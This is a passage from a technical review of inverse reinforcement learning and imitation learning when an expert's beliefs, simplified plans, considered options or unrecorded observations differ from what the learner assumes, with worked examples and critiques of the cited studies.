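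The method was tested on simulated users with scrambled controls. One user had the same confusion everywhere, such as pressing "left" and moving down, and another had a confusion that changed from square to square. The learner trained on 1,000 demonstrations per target. It recovered the internal models more accurately as the number of targets grew, and the consistent confusion was much easier to learn. The restriction helped with the consistent confusion but had mixed effects when the confusion varied.

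They then compared three ways of inferring rewards from the consistently confused user. For each method, they took the policy that was optimal for the inferred reward and measured how much true reward it collected.

| Treatment of the internal model | Result |
|---|---|
| Assume it equals the true dynamics | Failed to learn the reward |
| Infer it together with the reward | Better than random, but much worse than learning it first |
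| Learn it first from tasks with known rewards | Learned an accurate reward |

The comparison favours separate estimation, but the task was relatively easy because the user had one stable confusion and was otherwise nearly optimal. The joint method was also a variant of one earlier algorithm, so its poor result does not show that every joint method would do badly.

In another simulation, a user had to move a point to a target but believed there was no inertia. The user kept overshooting and either circled the target or left the area. After training on 49 targets, the learner correctly inferred that this user expected the point to stop as soon as the controls did. But it had to estimate only a few numbers, because Reddy and colleagues had already fixed the form of the equations of motion. They acknowledge that larger internal models would need better restrictions than theirs.

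In the final experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person provided five demonstrations for each of nine landing sites. The learner looked for the players' internal model among 100 randomly chosen settings of the game's physics. The best explanation was that people played as though the game ran more slowly and had weaker forces than it really did.

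The researchers used this internal model to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the system estimated where the player expected the lander to go and fired whichever thruster would best take it there in the real game. Players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a 7-point scale, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also went from 18 actions a minute to 84, while the lander's average speed fell by 30 per cent.

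Nobody can check a real person's internal model directly, so Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that they had learned the players' beliefs accurately. This evidence is indirect. A slower, steadier lander is probably easier for anyone to control, and the study compared the assistance only with no assistance, not with a system that slowed the lander without modelling beliefs. Players might also act as if they expect a slow game because they have slow reactions, or because they know the physics but plan with a simplified version of it.

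## When the expert plans with a simplified picture of the task

A Lunar Lander player may understand the game's physics but ignore most of it when deciding which key to press. Planning with every detail takes effort, so people often plan with a construal, a simplified version of the task that includes only some details. In this section, the expert has accurate information and plans sensibly with the details it attends to, but the learner does not know which details those are.

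### Choosing what to leave out

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, suggest that people weigh how good a plan a construal leads to against the effort of keeping its details in mind. They call this value-guided construal. A task contains a number of cause-and-effect relationships, such as being blocked by a particular wall. A construal $c$ is a subset of them, and the expert plans as if the others did not exist. Its value of representation is

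$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c).$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified task, $U(\pi_c)$ is the value of carrying out that plan in the real task, and $C(c)$ is the number of relationships in the construal.

In the street example, the only detail to attend to or ignore is the bike lane, and the mental effort of attending to it is worth −1. Suppose a collision is worth −50. A pedestrian who attends to the lane goes round it, which is worth 7.29, or 6.29 after subtracting the effort. A pedestrian who ignores the lane walks straight across, which is really worth −2.8, so attending is much better. If a collision is worth only −4, walking straight across is worth 6.4, with no effort to subtract. That is more than 6.29, so the pedestrian does better to ignore the lane, although anyone who attended to it would go round.

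What people overlook can therefore be evidence of what they value. Ignoring the lane is better whenever a collision is worth more than −4.55, so if pedestrians always pick the best construal, a step into the lane shows that $x$ is at least −4.55. A learner that assumes full attention would infer that $x$ is at least 0.45, and one that treats the oversight as an accident would infer nothing about $x$.

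To test their theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time, and participants rated how aware they had been of each on an eight-point scale. To get the theory's predictions, the researchers computed a plan for each of the 128 subsets of obstacles, scored each plan in the full maze, and calculated how likely each obstacle was to be in a participant's construal.

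Participants were more aware of the obstacles that the theory picked out. On a scale from 0 to 1, their awareness rose by 0.133 for each standard deviation of the predicted probability. People might also remember an obstacle just because they saw it or walked past it. So in later experiments, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to people who had no route to plan, and had others follow a trail of breadcrumbs along the original routes. The theory still helped to predict what the planners remembered after controlling for these groups' answers.

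It is less clear how people find a good construal. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that calculating a construal's exact value requires simulating the full task, which is more work than planning with every detail. For example, the pedestrian would have to work out how dangerous the lane is before deciding to ignore it.

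In the alternative model, people start with almost no details, imagine moving one step at a time, and add an obstacle only when they are about to run into it. Two of Ho and colleagues' experiments hid the obstacles until participants moved the mouse over them. The alternative model's predictions of which obstacles participants would uncover correlated with their behavior at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. In a memory experiment, the two models' correlations were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.93.

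If Chen and colleagues are right, the learner can infer less about the reward from an expert's oversight, because the oversight depends partly on which route the expert happened to imagine first. It may also depend on where the obstacles are. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) found that people tend to notice irrelevant obstacles that are close to relevant ones. This effect was strong in some people and almost absent in others, so a learner that applies one rule of attention to everyone will misjudge some of them.

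### Four reasons to pass an unlocked door

Rane and colleagues describe Alice, who wants coffee. She can go to a bakery she loves or a fast-food place she likes less. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice walks past the building and goes to the fast-food place. Her choice has at least four possible explanations.

| Reason | What happens | What would change her route |
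|---|---|---|
| Construal | She can see that the door is open, but plans as if all buildings were solid blocks | Drawing her attention to the door |
| False belief | She thinks the door is locked, as it was last week | Evidence that it is open |
| Missing information | She has no way to tell from the street whether it is locked, and does not want to risk a wasted walk | A sign, or a chance to try the handle |
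| Planning error | She takes the open door into account but miscalculates the route | More time, or a map with the route drawn on it |

Her walk looks the same in each case. A construal and a false belief also take the same form in the learner's likelihood, since both replace the true dynamics with the ones the expert plans with. But they can lead to different predictions if, for example, the bakery starts giving away cakes. Someone who had ignored the door to save effort might then look for a way in, while someone who was sure it was locked would not.

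Construals are also easier to list than beliefs. A construal only includes or omits each detail, so a task with seven optional details has 128 possible construals, while an internal model can assign any probability to any outcome. Ho and colleagues' first experiment used mazes that were visible throughout, so false beliefs and missing information are unlikely to explain what people overlooked.

### Three trips for coffee

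Rane and colleagues call the learner's task inverse construal. The learner infers the reward and the construal together. This works the same way as inferring rewards and beliefs together, except that the dynamics of the simplified task replace the internal model. The learner then finds the probability of a reward by adding up the joint probabilities of that reward and each possible construal.

Suppose the learner watches Alice make three trips in different parts of town. On the first trip, the bakery opens onto the street, and she goes there. On the other two, she can reach it only through unlocked buildings, and she goes to the fast-food place. The learner starts with even odds on which place she prefers and on whether she notices unlocked buildings. It assumes that she goes where her plan leads 95 per cent of the time and to the other place 5 per cent.

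| Alice prefers | Unlocked buildings | Probability of trip 1 | Probability of trips 2 and 3 | Joint posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Notices them | 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Bakery | Overlooks them | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.25% |
| Fast food | Notices them | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.95 | 4.75% |
| Fast food | Overlooks them | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.95 | 4.75% |

A reward-only learner assumes that Alice notices everything, so it compares only the two rows in which she notices the buildings. The odds in those rows are 19 to 1 in favour of fast food, so it assigns a 95 per cent probability to her preferring fast food, which she actually likes less. The joint learner considers all four rows and assigns a probability of about 90 per cent to her preferring the bakery.

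Without the trip on which the bakery was open, the joint learner would give the bakery a probability of only one third, because someone who prefers fast food would get it whether or not they noticed the buildings. More trips past unlocked buildings would leave the joint learner at about 90 per cent, and each one would multiply the reward-only learner's odds on the wrong answer by 19. A second trip to an open bakery would raise the joint learner's confidence to 99 per cent.

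The joint learner's conclusion depends little on its prior about Alice's attention. The learner favours the bakery as long as its prior gives her more than a 5 per cent chance of overlooking the buildings. A reward-only learner in effect sets that chance to zero. Rane and colleagues use Viano and colleagues' bound to show that the resulting loss in performance can be large.

### Can people do it?

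Rane and colleagues tested their method in three grids containing large blue blocks, some with light-blue notches that a walker could pass through. The notches represented the unlocked buildings, and a pink goal and a yellow goal represented the two places to get coffee. Each simulated walker preferred one of the goals and either used the notches or treated the blocks as solid, which gave four scenarios. In the hard scenario, a walker who preferred pink overlooked the notches and could reach the pink goal in only one of the three grids.

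The joint learner inferred the right preference in the hard scenario, while the reward-only learner assigned a high probability to the walker preferring yellow. In the scenarios where the walker understood notches, the two learners did about equally well.

The researchers then showed replays of the same walks to 100 people. They asked these people whether each walker preferred the pink goal and whether the walker had realised that it was possible to walk through notches.

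| Walker | Participants who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, understands notches | 99% |
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | 70% |
| Prefers yellow, understands notches | 98% |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | 98% |

In the hard scenario, 70 per cent of people answered correctly, well above what guessing would produce. Across the scenarios, participants' judgements about rewards correlated more strongly with the joint learner's (0.970) than with the reward-only learner's (0.757).

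These correlations are weak evidence that the joint learner is the better model of human judgement, because each is calculated from only four points. The approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.13 to nearly 1 for the joint learner and −0.75 to nearly 1 for the reward-only learner. The hard scenario provides stronger evidence, because the learners' inferences differ there and most participants' judgements matched the joint learner's.

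The instructions made this easier by telling participants that notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a goal may then seem inaccessible. The study therefore shows that most people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not how often they would think of it themselves. Even with the hint, 30 per cent got the hard scenario wrong.

The researchers gave the joint learner even more information by supplying the only two construals that the simulated walkers could have. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple set would be inadequate in the real world, where a person might overlook any of countless features.

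### A longer list of oversights

Adding construals can weaken the learner's conclusions. Suppose the learner in the coffee example also considers that Alice may attend only to the first open door she reaches. That door leads to the bakery on the first trip and to the fast-food place on the others. Under this construal, her preference doesn't affect how probable her three choices are. If all three construals start out equally likely, the learner's confidence in the bakery falls from 90 to 64 per cent. With ten such uninformative construals added to the original two, it falls to 52 per cent. A learner that allows every possible oversight on every trip can reconcile any preference with any choice, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

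A good prior over construals would limit this problem, and value-guided construal could supply one, because it makes costly oversights improbable. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, use it in this way for simulated drivers. They add a bias $H_\lambda$, whose weights $\lambda$ make a driver more or less likely to attend to certain kinds of object:

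$$P(c \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\mathrm{VOR}(s,c) + H_\lambda(s,c)\right).$$

The driver picks a construal at the start of each trip and keeps to it. The learner is given the reward and looks for the weights that make the driving most probable, summing the probability over all the construals the driver could have picked.

In a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and recorded 125 trips by each. The learner estimated the biases about ice and cones well, but had more trouble with the bias about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried a penalty of 100 and ended the trip, while hitting a cone carried a penalty of only 10. The danger of a parked car usually outweighed the bias, so drivers with different biases behaved alike. Inattention to a serious hazard can therefore be hard to detect from ordinary driving.

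In another test, a learner that assumed full attention had to explain the behavior of a driver who tended to ignore ice. The learner could adjust the noise, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between cones, but its best explanation was still poor. The policy it inferred was noisier than the driver's, sometimes missed the goal, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the driver crossed about equally often.

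The earlier result that every policy has some reward that fits it does not apply here, because it allows an arbitrary reward for every action in every state, and this learner could only add a bonus for ice. The driver also did not follow a single policy. Because it kept the same construal for a whole trip, its early moves helped predict its later ones, even given the current state. No policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce that pattern.

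Real traffic has too many construals to check one by one, since a scene with 15 other vehicles has 32,768 subsets of vehicles a driver could attend to. For ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, Banerjee and colleagues therefore considered only construals containing a single vehicle, which left 15 for a scene of that size. The learner reliably recovered three attention biases from about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. The simulated drivers did attend to only one vehicle each, so the test does not show what happens when that restriction is wrong. The researchers left inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

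Economists can infer both using models of rational inattention, in which each bit of information a person acquires about the current state has a cost. Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 method that tests whether a person's choices fit such a model and estimates the reward and the cost of information from the same choices. The method avoids listing construals one by one, but it assumes that people trade off information against reward optimally.

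### Options the expert never considered

Alice leaves an option out of her plan when she overlooks an unlocked building, while a pedestrian who overlooks a bike lane still considers crossing but misjudges its value. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies experts who judge each option correctly but consider a different set of options than the learner assumes. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A learner that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

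The probability that a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses an option depends on how that option compares with the others the expert considers, so a learner that is wrong about what those options are makes the wrong comparison.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids, where a walker's reward depended on lava, a goal and the length of the walk. They measured how much reward the learner lost compared with a learner that had the right set of options. A negative loss means the error helped.

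| The learner's set of options | Does the expert consider the best option? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Overlaps partly with the expert's | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Overlaps partly with the expert's | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every case, so most errors did not matter. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is zero if the expert would choose the same option from either set and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse, because swapping the two sets then turns any loss into an equal gain.

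A few extreme cases account for most of the largest mean loss. In one, the walker considered only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner compared this route only with shorter, safer ones and inferred that the walker liked both lava and long walks, when it actually disliked both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should assume too many options rather than too few, since a large set is more likely to contain something worse than what the expert chose. This advice does not help in the coffee example when Alice thinks that only the fast-food place is open. Her choice is then the worse of the learner's two options, even though the learner's set contains everything she considered. Assuming a large set protects the learner from inferring the exact opposite of the truth only if the expert considered at least two options.

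### When the learner's picture is poorer

The learner may also have a simplified picture of the task. For example, a human driver's reward might depend on whether a pedestrian looks distracted, while a self-driving car that learns from the driver has only distance sensors and cameras. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies learners that match the expert's feature counts but observe only some of the features the reward depends on.

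In one example, the expert is in a corridor of five cells and must move one cell left or right at every step. The rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and move back and forth between the last two cells, which earns an average of 0.75 a step in the long run. But the learner can observe only whether the expert is in the middle cell. Going to the left-hand end instead can produce the same number of visits to that cell, so a learner that matches this number may go left and earn an average of −0.75 a step.

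A worse demonstration would be safer here. If the expert moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, it earns 0.25 a step. The learner may still copy the mirror image, but would then earn −0.25 instead of −0.75. So when the learner lacks important features, an optimal demonstration may not be the best one to learn from.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger by a quantity called the teaching risk. Let $w^*$ be the list of true feature weights, scaled to length 1, and let the matrix $A$ turn the full features into those that the learner observes. The teaching risk is

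$$\rho = \max_{v:\,Av=0,\ \|v\|\le 1} \langle w^*, v\rangle.$$

The vectors $v$ are the changes in features that the learner cannot see, and $\rho$ measures how much such a change can affect the reward. If the learner matches all the feature counts it can see, its loss is at most $\rho$ times the distance between its full feature counts and the expert's.

In the corridor, the only cell the learner can observe has a reward of zero, so the risk is 1, the maximum. A sensor for the right-hand cell would lower it to 0.77, and sensors for both end cells would lower it to 0.45. The right-hand sensor alone would let the learner tell the best policy from its mirror image, yet the risk would still be 0.77, so the risk can overstate the danger. In simulations, Haug and colleagues also found that their bound was often too pessimistic.

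In one proposed method, a teacher adds whichever available feature lowers the risk most. In grids with 100 features, this worked much better than adding features at random and nearly as well as simulating the learner's progress with each feature. But the teacher needs to know the true reward to calculate the risk, so a learner alone cannot use this method to find out what it is missing.

A person can also tell the learner what it has missed. A single demonstration may fit many sets of features, so *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) has a language model use a spoken correction to add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific, or remove one that is irrelevant. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" might lead the robot to keep away from all electronics and stop tracking a bowl. The robot then infers the features' weights from demonstrations.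 On a scale from 0 for the worst reward to 1 for the best, an older method that could only add features scored 1 in simulated grids when a missing feature was the only problem, but only 0.59 when a feature was too specific.

Even a learner with all the right features cannot tell whether the expert attended to them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. In their model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

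$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\tau)\right),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature, $\theta_i$ is its weight in the reward and $\beta_i$ is the attention the person pays to it. Only the product of attention and weight affects behaviour. If the person pays no attention to the laptop, every weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

Merker and colleagues look for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. *Asking Smarter Questions*, another 2026 paper, uses the same kind of detection to direct people's attention when they compare possible robot behaviours.

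In Merker and colleagues' study, 12 people taught a real robot arm. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the feature, and got worse by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations. Showing people what the robot would currently do did not help either. The robot always named the right feature, and the researchers had told participants that all four features mattered. The study shows that directing people's attention can produce better demonstrations, but it does not test whether the robot can distinguish someone who overlooks a feature from someone who doesn't care about it.

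## When the expert's observations, memory or subgoals go unrecorded

An expert may also act on something missing from the learner's record. This may be a fact about the world, such as a patient's blood pressure, or something only the expert knows, such as where it made its last delivery or that it plans to go to the station first.

### Errors or a missing variable?

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is better for the 25 per cent of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors know each patient's blood pressure and always choose the better treatment. The dataset lists the treatments but omits blood pressure.

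Doctors choose B three times as often as A in the same recorded state. From this, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ infers that B is worth $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ more than A and that a quarter of the decisions are errors. In fact, every decision was right, and a variable is missing from the record. Both explanations give each patient a 25 per cent chance of receiving A, so they have the same likelihood, and data from more patients would not change the odds between them. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between the explanations depends on whether we trust the data collection or the doctors more.

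Repeated decisions about one patient can show that the choices have a persistent cause, but not whether that cause is a fact about the patient or a habit of the doctor. Suppose each patient is treated four times and their blood pressure stays the same. If the doctors made independent errors, one patient in 256 would receive A all four times. If the doctors followed blood pressure, one patient in four would. But one in four would also receive A every time if each patient kept the same doctor and a quarter of the doctors wrongly believed in A.

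Economists' dynamic discrete choice models build the missing information into the expert's state. As Rawat and Rust set it out, the full state is $(s, \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ contains the private part of each action's payoff. The assumption that this private information is independent from one step to the next then takes the form

$$p(s', \varepsilon' \mid s, \varepsilon, a) = g(\varepsilon' \mid s')\, p(s' \mid s, a),$$

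which also means that old private payoffs do not affect what happens next.

With the standard distribution of private payoffs, this model also estimates B's advantage at 1.1, but this is now an average, and in a quarter of cases a private payoff outweighs it. Blood pressure breaks the model's assumption because it persists and may affect how the patient responds. Rawat and Rust describe Bayesian methods from 2009 that can relax the assumption by simulating the hidden variables.

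Even a learner that assumes a variable is missing cannot infer how much harm a wrong treatment would do, because these doctors never give one. If the right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, giving everyone B is worth 0.75 on average. If B is instead worth −100 to patients with low blood pressure, the doctors make the same choices, but giving everyone B is worth −24.25 on average.

### Measuring what might be missing

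Benac and colleagues do not try to recover the missing variable. They ask how much the reward would have to change from one episode to the next for every expert to look nearly optimal. An episode is one complete record, such as a patient's stay in hospital. Their method, called Minimum-Perturbation IRL, gives episode $n$ the reward

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) z_{n,k,a}.$$

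Here $x$ is the recorded part of the state, and $\bar r$ is a base reward that all episodes share. Each $\mu_k$ is a point in the space of recorded states. Near that point, $z_{n,k,a}$ raises or lowers the reward for action $a$ in episode $n$, and the effect fades with distance. The size of the perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of the $z_{n,k,a}$. The formula has to fix the scale at which they enter the reward, because otherwise the learner could make them arbitrarily small and compensate with a larger multiplier.

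The learner fits the model in two phases:

1. It sets all perturbations to zero and looks for the base reward that best explains the recorded actions. It does not know the dynamics, so it uses the recorded transitions to keep each action's value roughly consistent with the reward and the value of what follows.
2. It freezes the base reward and fits the perturbations, with a penalty on their size. A further penalty keeps the action values for an unperturbed episode close to those from the first phase, so that any better fit has to come from the perturbations.

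Suppose doctors make a single choice between treatments A and B for each patient, and choose B three times as often as A. Benac and colleagues use a temperature of 0.3, which corresponds to $\alpha$ in the maximum-entropy model, so the first phase estimates that B is better by $0.3 \log 3 = 0.33$. For each recorded treatment to have a probability of 95 per cent, it needs an advantage of 0.88 over the other. A patient who received A therefore needs a perturbation of $0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21$, and a patient who received B needs $0.88 - 0.33 = 0.55$. The average over all patients is 0.72. If the doctors had given everyone B, the first phase could have explained every decision and the average would have been close to zero.

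### What the perturbations found

Benac and colleagues began with simulated navigation tasks in which the learner saw only the expert's position. In one, the expert moved to a central square and then went left or right, depending on a hidden bit. Two others added a second left-or-right choice. In the dependent version, one bit determined both choices, and in the independent version, each choice had its own bit.

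They also used a brain cancer simulator with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, as well as records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. In these tests, they hid different sets of variables from the learner. Accuracy is the percentage of the expert's actions that the learner matched. For the navigation tasks, it includes only actions at branching points.

| Task | Accuracy with base reward | Accuracy with perturbations | Average perturbation |
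|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two dependent choices | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent choices | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one variable hidden | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two tissue measures and time visible | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer, only time visible | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables visible | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
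| Intensive care, time and weak predictors visible | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, only time visible | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

In each group, the perturbation grew when the learner lost information relevant to the decisions. In the intensive-care data, adding variables that barely predicted treatment reduced the perturbation by less than 1 per cent, so it depends on more than the number of missing variables.

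The method also located the missing information. In the navigation tasks, the perturbations were concentrated around the branching points and fell into two groups when one bit was hidden and four when two were. When the cancer learner was given only time, it did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the large perturbations were near those months.

The measure does not give the number of missing bits. In the two-choice tasks, which differ only in their hidden context, the perturbation was about two and a half times as large for two missing bits as for one. The perturbation also depends on the temperature. Doubling the temperature in the treatment example would double the perturbation without changing the patients or the doctors, so Benac and colleagues keep it fixed when they compare sizes.

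The higher accuracy in intensive care is weak evidence that information was missing. The model had 30 points and four possible treatments, so each stay had 120 adjustable numbers, while an average stay contained only about 59 decisions. The penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but the learner still fits them to the same decisions they are meant to explain. Comparing perturbation sizes is more informative because all three tests used the same stays.

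Even with every recorded variable visible, the average perturbation was 5.63. Doctors may have noticed things at the bedside that the database lacks. They may also have made mistakes or had different habits, which the method would count as missing information because it assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal. The method also does not correct the base reward, which comes from the phase that ignores hidden context, so in the treatment example the base reward still favours B for everyone.

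### Copying an expert who knew more

A learner that only wants to do as well as the doctors still lacks the information they used. A cloned policy would give A to a random quarter of patients. Each patient would then receive the right treatment with probability

$$0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.625,$$

which is worse than giving everyone B. The clone matches how often the doctors use each treatment but not which patients receive it.

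*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a drone that films cars from above. It records their speeds and positions, but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simplified version with two actions, the drivers always choose the correct action and receive a reward of 1. Each action is equally likely to be correct, and the recorded variables don't indicate which one is. A policy trained to imitate the drivers from these recordings receives 0.5 on average, as would any other policy that used only the recorded variables.

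Zhang and colleagues work out when a learner can match the expert. They assume the learner has a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, but does not know the reward or how strong the effects are. They call the expert's performance imitable if the recorded data determine a policy that gives the same distribution of rewards as the expert's in every environment that fits the diagram.

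For a single decision, they prove that this is possible exactly when the learner can use some set of variables $Z$ that separates the expert's action from the reward in the diagram after all arrows leading out of the action are removed. This means that, once $Z$ is known, the action and the reward are connected only through the action's effects. The learner can then copy the expert's probability of each action given $Z$.

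So a hidden variable is harmless if it affects the reward only through the expert's choice. A driver might change lanes on a whim when both lanes are equally good, and a learner that changed lanes at random would do just as well. The tail light and blood pressure, however, are confounders, meaning that they influence the expert's choice and also determine which choice is best.

Giving the learner more variables can make imitation worse. In one simulation, the drone could also see whether the car on the left was braking. That car's driver responded to the same tail light as the expert and to the weather, which affected the reward. A clone used the braking as a clue to the tail light, so its actions depended on the weather, unlike the expert's. The distance between its distribution of rewards and the expert's was 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 2. For a learner that ignored the left-hand car, the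 distance was 0.002.

When the diagram alone does not make imitation possible, the recorded probabilities sometimes help. Suppose the treatment affects the patient's welfare only through a recorded measurement, and the learner can work out how each policy would change that measurement. The learner can then look for a policy that produces the same distribution of measurements as the doctors did. Such a policy would match the doctors' results across the whole group, but the patients who do well might not be the same ones who did well under the doctors.

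### Inferring a reward from confounded choices

An unrecorded observation can also mislead a learner that infers the reward first. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a driver responds to a car horn that the recording drone cannot hear, and always earns a reward of 1. In the recorded data, both actions therefore earn the same reward in every state. A standard learner concludes that the choice of action does not matter, and its policy earns only 0.5.

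The blood-pressure data would be misleading in the same way even if they included outcomes. The patients who received A did well, and so did those who received B. But the learner would have no evidence about what B does to patients with low blood pressure, because none of them received it.

Ruan and colleagues extend the condition for imitation to inverse reinforcement learning with several actions, building on *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022). At each step, either the action must no longer affect the reward, or the variables available to the learner must separate the action from the reward as before. The learner then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to the expert, across every reward and environment that fits the diagram and the data.

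This approach has an advantage over cloning when the expert is mediocre. In another example, the drone records everything that matters, but the driver picks between two actions at random and gets an average reward of 0.5. A clone would do the same, but a learner that knows the general form of the reward can find a policy that gets 1. In simulations in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a causal version of cloning also matched the expert, while causal inverse reinforcement learning did better by using the reward's known form.

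The outlook is worse if an unrecorded variable may affect the expert's action, its reward and the next state at every step. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues studied this case in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2024). They proved that, if every combination of events has some chance of appearing in the record, there is always an environment that fits the record but in which every policy available to the learner does worse than the expert. No learner can therefore guarantee to match the expert from such data alone.

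The proof uses limits on how good or bad each action could be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\tilde R(s,a)$ be the average reward when the expert took action $a$ in state $s$. If the learner took that action every time, its average reward would satisfy

$$\tilde R(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) \;\le\; R(s,a) \;\le\; \tilde R(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) + 1 - \pi(a \mid s).$$

The lower limit assumes that the action would have been worthless whenever the expert avoided it, and the upper limit assumes that it would have worked perfectly. If every patient did well under the doctors, giving everyone A would be worth between 0.25 and 1, and giving everyone B between 0.75 and 1. The highest value that can be guaranteed is therefore 0.75, while the doctors achieved 1.

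If hidden variables affect only the rewards or only the transitions, the learner may still be able to match the expert. Ruan and colleagues give an algorithm for each case. When only the rewards are affected, the learner may be able to make up for poorer choices by spending more time in good states. It can't do this in a task with a single decision.

These guarantees require the right causal diagram or knowledge of which parts of the task are confounded, and the demonstrations alone provide neither. Earlier algorithms were also suited only to short tasks with few variables. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) developed two algorithms for longer tasks. The new algorithms did much better than the earlier ones and sometimes beat the expert, while all the methods that ignored confounding failed to learn meaningful behaviour.

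### When the context gradually becomes clear

A learner has a better chance if the hidden context stays the same and affects what the learner observes. A patient's response to the first treatment, for example, could show which treatment they need next. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) find that a learner in this situation can go wrong by mistaking its own past actions for evidence about the context.

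In their simplest task, one of five levers is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which it is and usually pulls it. After each pull, a signal shows whether the lever was right, but the signal is sometimes wrong. The learner does not know the correct lever $c$, so it updates its beliefs using the history $h$:

$$P(c \mid h) \propto P(c) \prod_i \pi_E(a_i \mid c)\, P(o_i \mid a_i, c).$$

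Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $o_i$ is the signal after pull $i$. This formula is correct when the expert chose the actions, but the factor $\pi_E$ does not belong in it when the learner chose them, because the learner's uninformed choice of lever is no evidence about which lever is correct.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90 per cent of the time and the signal is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and receives a negative signal. Without the factor $\pi_E$, the probability that this lever is correct falls from 20 to 10 per cent. With the factor, it rises to 79 per cent, because the learner treats its own random pull as an expert's, and an expert would probably have pulled the correct lever. The learner then pulls the same lever again and counts that pull as further evidence, so the probability soon approaches 100 per cent.

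Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In some settings, the learner was still pulling its first lever after 2,000 steps and was right only by chance, in one episode out of five. Small changes in the reliability of the expert or the signal could determine whether the learner succeeded completely or failed. If the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, the formula implies that the learner starts to escape latching when the signal's error rate falls below about 3 per cent.

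A learner can avoid latching by training on its own behaviour, either by practising in the environment or by asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Swamy and colleagues prove that such a learner can match the expert's average reward in the long run if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes can be corrected. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning trains this way, since it compares the results of its own policy with the expert's. Cloning has a much weaker guarantee, which allows errors to add up over the whole episode, and for some tasks no stronger guarantee is possible.

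In a more complex experiment, a simulated robot had to run at a speed that only the expert knew, and the learner could see only whether the robot was too fast or too slow. Adding the last five steps of history made a cloned policy perform worse on average, but it did not have this effect on a learner that could query the expert.

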